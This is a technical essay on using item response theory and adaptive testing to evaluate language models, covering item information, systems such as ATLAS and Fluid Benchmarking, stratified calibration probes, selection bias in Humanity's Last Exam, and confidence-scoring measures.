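To calculate a model's chance of passing an item, a tester needs the item's difficulty and discrimination and the model's ability, θ. The tester has to estimate a new model's θ from its results on some of the items. Running the whole bank would be wasteful, because a strong model passes nearly all the easy items, and those passes reveal little about how strong it is. Adaptive testing avoids this by using the current estimate of θ to choose the next item. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) traces the idea to Frederic Lord in 1971.

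### How much one result reveals

Let y be 1 if the model passes an item and 0 if it fails. In the two-parameter model, the log-likelihood of that result has a slope of a(y − p) with respect to θ. Fisher information is the variance of that slope. Since y has a variance of p(1 − p), the information from one item is

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

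SE(θ) = 1 / √(Σ I)

The factor p(1 − p) falls from its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so a result that was nearly certain in advance hardly changes the estimate. Information also increases with the square of discrimination, so an item with a = 2 provides as much information as four items with a = 1 at the same p.

A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 1/0.3², or about 11.1. With a = 1.5, an item at p = 0.5 supplies 0.5625, so the tester needs 20 items. An item at p = 0.95 supplies only 0.107, so the tester needs 104. The table gives the number of items for other cases, which is the same for p and 1 − p.

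| Success probability | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 178 | 45 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 70 | 31 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 494 | 124 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.95 | 936 | 234 | 104 | 59 |

Steep items supply more information than shallow ones only near their own difficulty. Two units away, an item with a = 2.5 supplies 0.04 and an item with a = 1 supplies 0.10. Guessing also lowers the information. On a four-option question with a guessing floor of 0.25 and a = 1.5, an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability supplies 0.34 instead of 0.56, so the test needs 33 items instead of 20.

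### Three turns of the loop

The tester starts with a prior for θ, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The software picks the unused item with the most information at the current estimate, the model attempts it, and the software updates the estimate. This repeats until a stopping rule applies.

One common estimate is the θ that is most probable given the prior and all the results so far. With the standard normal prior, it solves

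θ = Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)

where each pᵢ itself depends on θ. The standard error is then about 1/√(1 + Σ I), because the prior contributes 1 unit of information. Suppose every item in the bank has a = 1.5 and the model passes the first two items and fails the third.

| Item | Difficulty b | Predicted p | Result | New θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.50 | Pass | 0.49 | 0.82 |
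| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Pass | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.49 | Fail | 0.58 | 0.62 |

After the model passes the first item, the equation is θ = 1.5(1 − p). Its solution is θ = 0.49, where p is 0.675, so the next item has a difficulty of about 0.5. After the third result, the total information is 2.56, so about 16 more well-matched items would reduce the standard error to 0.3.

The simplest stopping rules are a fixed number of items and a target standard error. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) converts the standard error into a reliability, 1 − SE², so a standard error of 0.3 gives a reliability of 0.91. For a calibration probe, the tester should also convert the standard error into a range for p, which can be wide even at that reliability. If SE = 0.3 and a = 1.5, an item chosen for even odds has a 95% range of 0.29 to 0.71,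 and an item chosen for p = 0.9 has a range of 0.79 to 0.96. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would narrow the first range to 0.43 to 0.57, but would take about 178 items.

The raw score on an adaptive test is nearly useless, because every model passes about half of its items if the bank is large enough. The test has to report θ instead, or the success rate that θ predicts on the full bank. For the Rasch model, *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* proves that the estimate of θ converges on the true ability as the test gets longer, even though the test chooses items based on earlier results.

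### The main systems

Four recent systems apply this loop to language models. Hofmann and colleagues built Fluid Benchmarking. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ATLAS. Truong and colleagues added adaptive testing to HELM, Stanford's framework for evaluating language models, in 2025. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to continuous scores.

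| System | IRT model | Models used for item fitting | Benchmarks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Benchmarking | Two-parameter | 102 | ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande | Random items and five published ways of shortening or hardening benchmarks |
| ATLAS | Three-parameter | About 90% of a pool of over 3,000 | ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande | 100 random items and two published short versions, tinyBenchmarks and metabench |
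| HELM | Rasch | 183 | 22 HELM datasets | Random items |
| Continuous scores | One discrimination per dataset and metric | 17 at a time, from 21 | Five text-generation datasets | Random items and a fixed subset |

Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on checkpoints saved during the training of six models. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its accuracy rank on another that tests the same capability. With 50 random items scored by accuracy, the prediction was off by 15.2 places on average. Scoring random items by the IRT ability estimate θ reduced this to 11.1, and also choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 8.8. With the same two changes, a measure of how much scores jumped between successive checkpoints fell from 19.1 to 15.7 and then to 6.5. IRT scoring therefore produced most of the improvement in prediction, while adaptive selection made the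 scores steadier. Steadiness matters more for a probe, because an error in θ shifts the predicted p of every item.

Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. A separate demonstration used the standard error to decide when to stop testing. One model needed around 20 HellaSwag items early in its training and over 80 midway through, so a fixed test length would have been too long for some versions of the model or too short for others.

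ATLAS starts with the item closest to θ = 0, then picks each later item at random from the five most informative. It stops once the standard error reaches a threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. With a threshold of 0.1, it used 41 HellaSwag items on average, and its estimates differed from the full-bank abilities by 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On WinoGrande, it did about as well as metabench with 70 items instead of 133.

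The advantage was smaller when Li, Tang and colleagues converted the abilities back into benchmark accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the ATLAS estimate was off by 2.3 percentage points with 48 items, and the estimate from 100 random items was off by 2.1. So for a tester who only wants a benchmark score, ATLAS gives a shorter test but not necessarily a more accurate one. The evidence for ATLAS is better for estimating θ, which a calibration probe needs.

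The HELM system uses the Rasch model because Truong and colleagues found that adding discrimination or guessing parameters did not improve predictions, probably because they had too few AI models. With this model, the software picks the item whose difficulty is closest to θ. In simulations with 200 artificial test-takers, adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random testing to reach 95% reliability, and up to 86% fewer.

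They report reaching 95% reliability in 31 questions on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. A Rasch item supplies at most 0.25 units of information, so 31 items give a standard error of at least 0.36. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, as in their simulation, 95% reliability should take about 76 perfectly matched items. The percentage savings may still be about right, but 31 questions isn't a safe number to plan a test around.

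The Stanford team also tried the method on a real model, but only on one, Llama 3.1 8B, and with one dataset, the online comments in Civil Comments. They had left the model out of the item fitting. Over the first 200 questions, the method's estimate of the model's ability was closer to the full-dataset value than the estimate from random selection. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, so testers probably can't rely on it for question difficulties on newer benchmarks.

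### Continuous scores

Summaries and translations usually get a score between 0 and 1 rather than a pass or a fail. Balkır and colleagues keep the logistic curve but use it for the expected score, μ. They assume that actual scores vary around μ with a variance of kμ(1 − μ), where k measures the noise. The information that guides item selection is then

I ≈ μ(1 − μ)/k

This is the earlier formula with k = 1/a². (The full expression has a second term, which they drop because it rarely changes which item comes first.)

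The method is meant to rank models, so its stopping rule is also different. Testing stops when the order of every pair of adjacent models in the ranking is known with 95% confidence, or when the budget runs out. If the order of a pair is still uncertain, the software gives the next item to whichever of the two models is expected to reduce the uncertainty more for its cost.

They ranked four held-out models at a time, using the equivalent of about 20 items per model, or 2% of a full evaluation. The rank correlation with the full results (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.75 with adaptive selection, compared with 0.62 for random items and 0.71 for a fixed subset of the most discriminating items. The adaptive method and the fixed subset each won on four of the nine combinations of dataset and metric. Adaptive selection looked more useful on three models from unfamiliar families, with a τ of 0.76 compared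 with 0.63 for the fixed subset. On those models, the fixed subset produced a roughly reversed ranking on both TruthfulQA metrics.

The adaptive method's confident comparisons of pairs were right 99% of the time, but it reported 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% in the full evaluation. Balkır and colleagues estimate that it takes about 70 later model evaluations to make up for the resources spent on item fitting. A calibration probe also still needs a pass mark, because the tester has to compare stated confidence with success or failure.

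### When the item parameters are wrong

The standard error formula assumes that the item parameters are exact. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* (Fink, König and Frey, 2025) explains that random errors in these parameters make the reported standard errors too small, and that large errors also make the ability estimates less accurate, especially at the extremes of ability.

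Adaptive selection makes this worse because it favours items with high estimated discriminations, and some of those estimates are high by chance. Suppose the software picks items with an estimated a of 2.5 and a true a of 1.5. At p = 0.5, eight of them appear to bring the standard error below 0.3, but it is actually 0.47. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test* warns that the problem grows as the test gets shorter relative to the bank. In the health questionnaire it studied, estimated discriminations correlated 0.82 with their standard errors.

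ATLAS may have this problem. If errors are normally distributed, a standard error of 0.1 implies an average absolute error of about 0.08, but ATLAS's was 0.157 on HellaSwag and 0.155 on WinoGrande. Reaching 0.1 in 41 items also requires an average information of about 2.4 per item, which takes discriminations above 3 even if the model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. Some of the discrepancy may have other causes, such as a second dimension of ability, but I would not assume the standard error was really 0.1.

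A tester can check the standard errors by giving several models two adaptive tests with no items in common. If the true standard error is 0.3, the two ability estimates for a model should differ by less than about 0.8 in 95% of cases. Using the Rasch model prevents the software from selecting items because their discrimination was overestimated, but it ignores real differences in discrimination between items.

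### Overused items and early mistakes

Adaptive testing tends to give models of similar ability the same items. If those items leak into training data, the bank loses its most useful items first. Neglected items collect no new results, so their parameter estimates can't be improved. *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration* reports simulations in which fully adaptive selection left 12% to 16% of items underused in one design, compared with none under random selection.

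Picking at random from the few best items, as ATLAS does, spreads use across more items. Li, Tang and colleagues report an item exposure rate (the share of models that get an item) below 12% on every benchmark. This is presumably an average, because every model starts with the same item. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* cautions that random picking may not hold the most popular items to a target rate. The Sympson-Hetter method is stricter. If simulations show that the software would select an item for 60% of models and the limit is 20%, the software gives the selected item to the model only one time in three and otherwise moves on to another.

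A tester can also lower an item's priority as it approaches its limit. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* gives the remaining quota as

f = (r − n/N) / r

where r is the maximum exposure rate and n of the N models so far have seen the item. With a limit of 20%, an item that 8 of 50 models have seen has f = 0.2, and the software multiplies its information by that.

Early mistakes make an adaptive test waste items of the wrong difficulty. Suppose a model with a true ability of 2 fails the first item in the worked example because of a grading error. Its estimate drops to −0.49, so the next item has a difficulty of about −0.5. The model has a 98% chance of passing that item, which therefore supplies 0.05 units of information instead of 0.56. The estimate will recover with more items, but a short test may end before it does.

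The adaptive design for PISA, the international school assessment, reduces this risk by making early choices more random. As *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* describes, the software ranks each unused item by

w = (1 − s)R + sI

where I is its information, R is a random number between zero and the highest information available, and s is the fraction of the test already completed. The first choice is entirely random, and the last ones depend almost entirely on information. This also spreads the use of items. A minimum test length, such as ATLAS's 30 items, gives the estimate time to recover too.

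### Slow and expensive agent tasks

An adaptive test can't start an item until it has scored the previous one. This hardly matters for short questions, but 20 agent tasks of two hours each would take 40 hours in sequence and two hours in parallel.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares the methods for a data-analysis agent at Meta. They fitted the items on 287 runs of a 519-question benchmark and tested the methods on 287 later runs. The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points. The fixed subset has one question from each of many difficulty levels.

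| Questions run | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, Rasch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |

Rasch-based adaptive testing was worse than random selection on short tests. A version with several dimensions of ability beat random selection at every length and had an error of 1.97 points at 100 questions, which suggests that a single θ described this agent poorly. She and Lin still deployed the fixed subsets because their system runs questions in parallel and because using the same questions every time makes it easier to see what changed between versions.

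An adaptive test can also choose items in batches rather than one at a time. *SecProbe* (2026), a system for testing coding agents on security vulnerabilities, starts with a broad batch of tasks. It then aims each new batch at the ability levels where it has many agents but little information, and creates new tasks if the pool has no suitable ones. The batches shrink as these gaps close, and testing stops when the largest remaining gap falls below a threshold.

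The same approach works for a single model, with a small loss of information. A first batch of five tasks with a = 1.5 and difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 supplies 1.4 units of information about a model with θ = 0 and 1.2 about a model with θ = 1.5. Five perfectly matched tasks would supply 2.8. The tester can make up the difference with two or three extra tasks. With two-hour tasks, five rounds of five would take 10 hours instead of 40. The tester should then draw the probe from other tasks, because tasks near p = 0.5 can't be used to measure the model's confidence on tasks it will almost certainly pass or fail.

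## Spreading the probe items across success probabilities

An adaptive test settles on items that the model passes about half the time, because those give the most information about its ability, but they give little about its confidence. A model that states 50% confidence on every item looks perfectly calibrated on them, although it is underconfident on easy items and overconfident on hard ones. To find these errors, the tester has to include items that the model will almost certainly pass and items that it will almost certainly fail.

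Spreading the items out loses only a modest amount of information about ability. If a tester divides them evenly among success probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.17, compared with 0.25 when every item is at 0.5, so the spread set supplies 68% as much information. With a = 1.5, a standard error of 0.3 takes about 29 spread items instead of 20 matched ones. However, a set bunched at 0.5 can't show how confidence changes with difficulty. To assemble the spread set, the tester must first know roughly where the model's ability lies, so the test needs two stages.

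### A two-stage design

The tester first estimates θ with an adaptive test or a fixed batch of items. Twenty or thirty items are often enough. The tester then uses the fitted parameters to calculate p for every item the model hasn't yet seen, and sorts the suitable ones into five strata centred on 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest stratum might contain items with a predicted p between 0.05 and 0.15. To form the probe, the tester draws items at random from each stratum, and only these items count towards the calibration result.

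The probe excludes the items used to estimate the model's ability, so that the same luck doesn't affect both the probe's difficulty and the model's score. Items should be drawn at random within each stratum, because picking those with the highest estimated discrimination would favour items whose discrimination was overestimated.

The strata should also resemble one another in everything except difficulty. If all the items at 0.9 are multiple-choice questions and all the items at 0.1 are repair tasks, a model could get its confidence roughly right by recognising the format. The tester should then shuffle the whole set. If the items ran from easy to hard, anything that changed during the run, such as an update to the model or a fault in the grader, would look like an effect of difficulty.

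After the run, the tester compares observed accuracy with the target in each stratum. The pattern of any mismatch helps identify its cause. The table assumes a = 1.

| | Target 0.1 | Target 0.3 | Target 0.5 | Target 0.7 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability underestimated by 0.5 logits | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Difficulties wrong at random, by 1.5 logits (standard deviation) | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

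An error in θ shifts the success rates of all five strata in the same direction, while noisy difficulty estimates pull them towards the middle. The probe still works in both cases, because the strata stay in order and the tester can label each one with its observed accuracy. But moving individual items between strata after seeing the outcomes would ruin the probe.

### How many items a stratum needs

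Say the model's mean confidence in a stratum differs from its true success rate by δ. With a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists), the number of independent items is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p)/δ²

For a 10-point gap at p = 0.5, this gives 7.84 × 0.25/0.01 = 196.

| Success probability | Items to detect 10 points | Items to detect 5 points | Detectable gap with 20 items |
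|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 71 | 283 | 19 points |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 165 | 659 | 29 points |
| 0.5 | 196 | 784 | 31 points |

Detecting a 10-point gap in all five strata takes 668 items in total. The outer strata take fewer items than the middle ones, but a 10-point error matters more there. Someone who relies on a model's work without checking it will care whether 95% confidence means a 95% or a 90% success rate, and detecting that 5-point difference takes 283 items.

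The formula treats the model's confidence as fixed within the stratum. If confidence varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the outcomes, the variance at p = 0.5 rises from 0.25 to 0.29, which increases the number of items required from 196 to about 227. A tester should also check which comparison a planning tool assumes. The Python library *evalci* (2026) uses a formula for the difference between two models' success rates. For a 10-point difference near p = 0.5, the formula gives roughly 390 items per model, more than the 196 above because both rates are uncertain.

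Small strata need more care with error bars. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. A model with a 10% chance of success on each of 20 items has a 12% chance of failing them all. If it does, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never succeeds. An exact binomial interval for the same result runs from 0 to 0.17.

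The same paper deals with questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. It treats each group's success rate as a random draw around the overall rate, with a parameter d that controls how closely the groups agree. The correlation between two outcomes in the same group is 1/(d + 1). If a stratum has five tasks from each software repository and d is 4, the correlation is 0.2. Each task then provides 1/(1 + 4 × 0.2), or 56%, as much information as an independent one, so it takes 353 tasks to match the 196 independent items.

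### Making do with few agent tasks

Running an ordinary coding agent on 668 tasks may be affordable, since the cost Ge and colleagues cite for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes to $0.70 to $1 per task. But that benchmark alone is too small to fill five strata that need 668 tasks, and most of its tasks may be far too easy for a current model. For tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, a tester might have 100 in total, or 20 per stratum, and could detect only very large errors in any one stratum.

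Repeated runs of the same task add less information than the same number of independent outcomes would. Running 40 tasks five times each yields 200 outcomes, but if two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.2, those outcomes give about as much information as 111 independent ones.

Pooling the strata reduces the number of items needed by much more. The average gap over five equal strata has a variance of 0.17/N, where N is the total number of items, so detecting an average gap of 10 points takes about 135 items instead of 668. With 100 items, the detectable average gap is about 12 points. However, overconfidence on hard items can cancel underconfidence on easy ones in the average.

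A second pooled figure, the average gap in the two hardest strata minus the average gap in the two easiest, deals with this. With n items per stratum, the variance of this difference is 0.15/n, so 100 tasks can detect a difference of about 24 points. In LifeEval, the chat models' gap rose by 0.732 for each unit of difficulty. The hard and easy pairs of strata are 0.6 apart, so the same slope here would imply a difference of 44 points, which 100 tasks would easily detect. The reasoning models' slope of 0.168 would imply only 10 points, which would take nearly 600 tasks to detect. So with 100 agent tasks, a tester can reasonably report the average gap and whether confidence responds to difficulty at all, but not five separate gaps.

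### Items chosen because a model failed them

If a tester fills the hardest stratum with items the model has already failed, the stratum will be easier than it looks, because a model can fail an item once that it often passes. Suppose a bank holds 500 items that a model passes 90% of the time and 500 that it passes 30% of the time. The tester runs each item once and keeps the failures, about 50 from the easier group and 350 from the harder one. On a fresh attempt at these 400 items, the model would pass about 45 from the easier group and 105 from the harder one, or 37.5% altogether, although it failed all of them the first time.

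Because of regression to the mean, a model will sometimes succeed on items it failed before, and requiring more failures reduces this effect slowly. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the attempts are independent, an item that the model has failed k times in a row has an average success probability of 1/(k + 2). That average is 1/3 after one failure and reaches 0.1 after eight.

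Scoring the model's confidence against the original failures is a worse mistake. A perfectly calibrated model would state an average confidence of 37.5% on the 400 items, but the old record shows it getting none right. Retesting the model on these items fixes the problem if it failed them by chance, but not if it gives the same wrong answer every time. A 90% pass rate may mean that the model always gets nine out of ten such items right and always gets the tenth wrong. In that case, the tester has selected only items that the model always gets wrong. Its average confidence on them is still 37.5%, so it looks badly overconfident even though it was calibrated on the full bank. To avoid this, the tester has to choose items using difficulties fitted to other models, without looking at the tested model's own results.

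### Humanity's Last Exam as a filtered set

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions that many developers use to report both accuracy and calibration. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic check that tried every submission on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tried text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer advanced only if every model tested failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one succeeded. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

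The calibration measure is a root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE. It squares the error in each confidence bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large errors count for more. The last two models in the table answered only the text questions.

| Model | Used as a filter | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 | 84 |
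| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 88 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 | 83 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4 | 80 |

Phan and colleagues read the high calibration errors as a sign of confabulation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could answer everything wrongly with 0% confidence and have a calibration error of zero. A more basic problem for the four filter models is that questions were included because these models failed them. This filter alone could, in principle, produce errors this large. About 81% of attempts didn't lead to a question that passed the filter. A model that answered 81% of the submitted questions correctly and always stated 81% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on those questions, but overconfident by up to 81 points on the ones that passed.

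The real filter models can't have been right that often, because a correct answer from any one of them was enough to reject a question. The table also only weakly supports the idea that the filter explains much. The errors average 86 for the filter models and 80.5 for the others, but the ranges overlap, and the others are mostly newer. Models outside the filter may share the filter models' mistakes, or they may be overconfident on hard questions. Measuring their confidence on the rejected submissions would help show which.

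Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of selection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by using 18 different "adversary" models to filter easy examples out of evaluation sets. The ranking of the other models could depend heavily on which adversary they used. On two datasets that people had written to be difficult for a particular model, that model did disproportionately badly. The filtering also tended to keep examples whose answers human annotators disagreed about.

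That last finding matters for HLE, because selecting questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong answer keys. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 16 wrong or unphysical answers among 99 physics questions.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on calibration. They approved 668 of the questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On text-only items with a corrected question or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. On the full text-only set, its calibration error fell from 45 to 36, and the errors of the six other models in their results fell by 7 to 10 points. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's apparent miscalibration therefore came from faulty questions. The true share could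 be smaller, because model answers helped to flag the faulty items and propose corrections, or larger, because the uncertain questions are still in the set.

HLE's scoring also adds a little overconfidence, because its automatic judge is instructed to record a confidence of 100 when a response contains none, whereas Hathidara's default is 50.

Newer models have much lower calibration errors, but most of this improvement can come from higher accuracy alone. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of 45. GPT-4o's error was 89, and always stating 100% at its accuracy would have given 97. The top model is therefore nearly as close to constant certainty as GPT-4o was. The runner-up, with an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20,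 is a much clearer improvement.

In September 2026, the organisers released a version of HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated fork of HLE, with some easy questions replaced by harder ones. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but if questions count as easy because current models answer them correctly, it also repeats the selection of questions that models fail. HLE can still supply hard items for a probe, provided that the tester re-estimates their difficulties, checks the answer keys and gets easier items from other sources.

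### Reweighting to the work a model actually does

Equal strata suit a diagnosis, but they don't resemble anyone's workload. Suppose a probe gives these results:

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Gap | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Weight, easy daily work | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
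| Weight, difficult research | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, the average gap is 0.14. To estimate the gap for a particular use, the tester multiplies each stratum's gap by the share of real tasks at that difficulty and adds up the results. For easy daily work, this gives

0.60 × (−0.05) + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.07 × 0.25 + 0.03 × 0.30 ≈ 0.02

For the difficult research, it gives 0.21. The same answers from one model therefore support either "well calibrated on average" or "badly overconfident", depending on who will use it.

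The 0.02 is small partly because positive and negative errors cancel. The weighted average absolute error for the easy work is 0.08. Users would still occasionally see 55% confidence on tasks that succeed 30% of the time. If mistakes on those rare tasks are especially serious, the tester may want to weight the strata by how serious an error is as well as by frequency.

The weights usually come from a sample of logged tasks whose difficulty the tester has predicted from their text or rated with a rubric, so errors in those estimates carry over into the weights. The weights also go out of date, since people tend to give a model harder work once they trust it. Reweighting corrects only for difficulty. It assumes that the model's confidence on a probe item with p = 0.3 is typical of its confidence on real tasks with p = 0.3, which is doubtful if the probe consists of exam questions and the real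 tasks are customer emails.

Weighting also affects precision. With 100 items in each stratum, the standard error of the gap for easy work is 0.021, and most of that error comes from the stratum at p = 0.9. A tester who cares only about the gap for easy work should put about half of all the items in that stratum, which cuts the total needed for the same precision by roughly 40%. The strata should stay equal in size if the tester wants to reuse the results for other workloads.

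### Staircase procedures in research on people

Psychologists who study metacognition, people's ability to judge their own performance, have often held accuracy constant instead. They usually do this with a staircase, which makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after one wrong answer. The difficulty settles where the two moves are equally likely, so p² = 0.5 and the accuracy p is about 71%. One memory test in *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* works this way, starting with two shapes to remember and adding or removing one at a time.

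Researchers equalise accuracy because people who perform better on a task also tend to look better at judging their answers. But a staircase reaches its 71% accuracy by mixing difficulties, and Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, found that this mixture biases the result. They reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For each person, they compared all 500 trials with the roughly 122 trials at the contrast that person had seen most often.

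People performed the task about equally well in both sets of trials. But all five measures of metacognitive ability were higher when the trials were mixed in difficulty, with moderate effect sizes (Cohen's d of 0.57 to 0.63). The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by confidence rose by 0.034. The inflation remained when Rahnev and Fleming equalised the number of trials, and it was larger for people whose staircases had varied more. Their explanation is that mixing makes it easier to tell which answers to trust, most obviously when half the trials are impossible and half are trivial.

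A stratified probe is designed to have this effect, and the effect is large. Suppose a model's stated confidence always equals the success probability of the item's stratum (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9) but carries no other information about which items it will pass. With five equal strata, its AUC is 0.82 over the whole probe, even though its AUC within each stratum is 0.5, no better than chance.

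Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single level of difficulty, or analysing each level separately and averaging the results. The second option suits a stratified probe well, but for AI models the differences between levels also matter. Recognising that a task is hard is useful, and Claude Haiku 3's nearly constant confidence in LifeEval shows that models can't be assumed to do it. A tester should therefore report AUC both overall and within strata, and shouldn't compare overall figures from probes with different mixes of difficulty. Rahnev and Fleming's finding concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not the signed gap.

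A staircase that holds every model at 71% accuracy would be a poor calibration probe, because a model that always stated 70% confidence would pass it. Staircases are better suited to the first stage. In *Knowing that you know that you know?*, participants spent about three minutes on two interleaved staircases, and the average of the last few turning points set the difficulty of the main task.

Researchers can also correct for differences in performance after testing. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) did this for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. It measured how well a model tells the two kinds of sentence apart (d′), then calculated the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings (meta-d′). A meta-d′/d′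 ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all the information behind its answers. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

The correction sometimes changed the conclusion. AUC largely followed d′ across the nine model-task combinations (rank correlation 0.9), and in one comparison the combination with the higher AUC had the lower ratio. But the method is designed for two-choice tasks, and each estimate took 10,000 to 20,000 trials, which rules it out for most work with agents.

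## Scoring stated confidence against outcomes and modelled probabilities

A probe gives the tester a stated confidence c for every item. The measures so far all compare c with the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. The tester can also compare c with the success probability p that IRT predicts from the model's ability and the item's difficulty.

Comparing a model's stated confidence c with its modelled probability of success p is useful because we can learn little from a single outcome y. If a model states 60% confidence and fails, its true chance of success might have been 60% or 10%. Measured against p, 60% confidence is about right on an item with p = 0.6 and far too high on an item with p = 0.1, whether or not the model succeeded. The difference c − p is also less noisy per item because it doesn't depend on luck in that attempt, whereas at even odds luck gives c − y a standard deviation of 0.5.

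Some of the luck returns through θ, because the tester estimates θ from outcomes. In the Rasch model, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ solves

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

so the average p equals the accuracy on the items used to estimate θ. If those are also the probe items, the signed gap is exactly the same with either reference. If θ comes from separate items, an error of 0.3 logits shifts p by about 0.07 on every item near even odds, and adding probe items doesn't shrink that shift.

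Modelled probabilities help most when the tester looks at one level of difficulty at a time. For example, if 100 Rasch items are split into five equal strata, with success probabilities (p) from 0.1 to 0.9, the observed success rate in the hardest stratum has a standard error of 0.07. The modelled p has a standard error of 0.02, because the other 80 items also contribute to the estimate of the AI model's ability, θ. Getting that precision from outcomes alone would take about nine times as many items in the stratum. However, the 0.02 figure assumes that the Rasch model and the item difficulties are correct.

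*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) proposes a similar comparison to test whether language models answer like people. It treats a language model as one imaginary test-taker and compares the probability the language model assigns to the correct answer with the prediction of an IRT model fitted to people's responses. A good match does not show that the language model's probabilities reflect its own chance of answering correctly.

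### Latent Confidence Alignment Error

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, use modelled p to score a model's self-assessment. They argue that without a measure of difficulty, a tester can't tell whether a mismatch between confidence and outcome reflects poor self-assessment or a sensible response to a hard question. Their measure, Latent Confidence Alignment Error (LCAE), compares two probabilities of failure: the one that the Rasch model predicts and the one that the language model states. Swapping both for probabilities of success gives the same value, so in the notation used here

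LCAE = −(1/N) Σ [pᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

This is the cross-entropy between p and c. Replacing pᵢ with yᵢ gives the ordinary log loss, which is also a strictly proper scoring rule.

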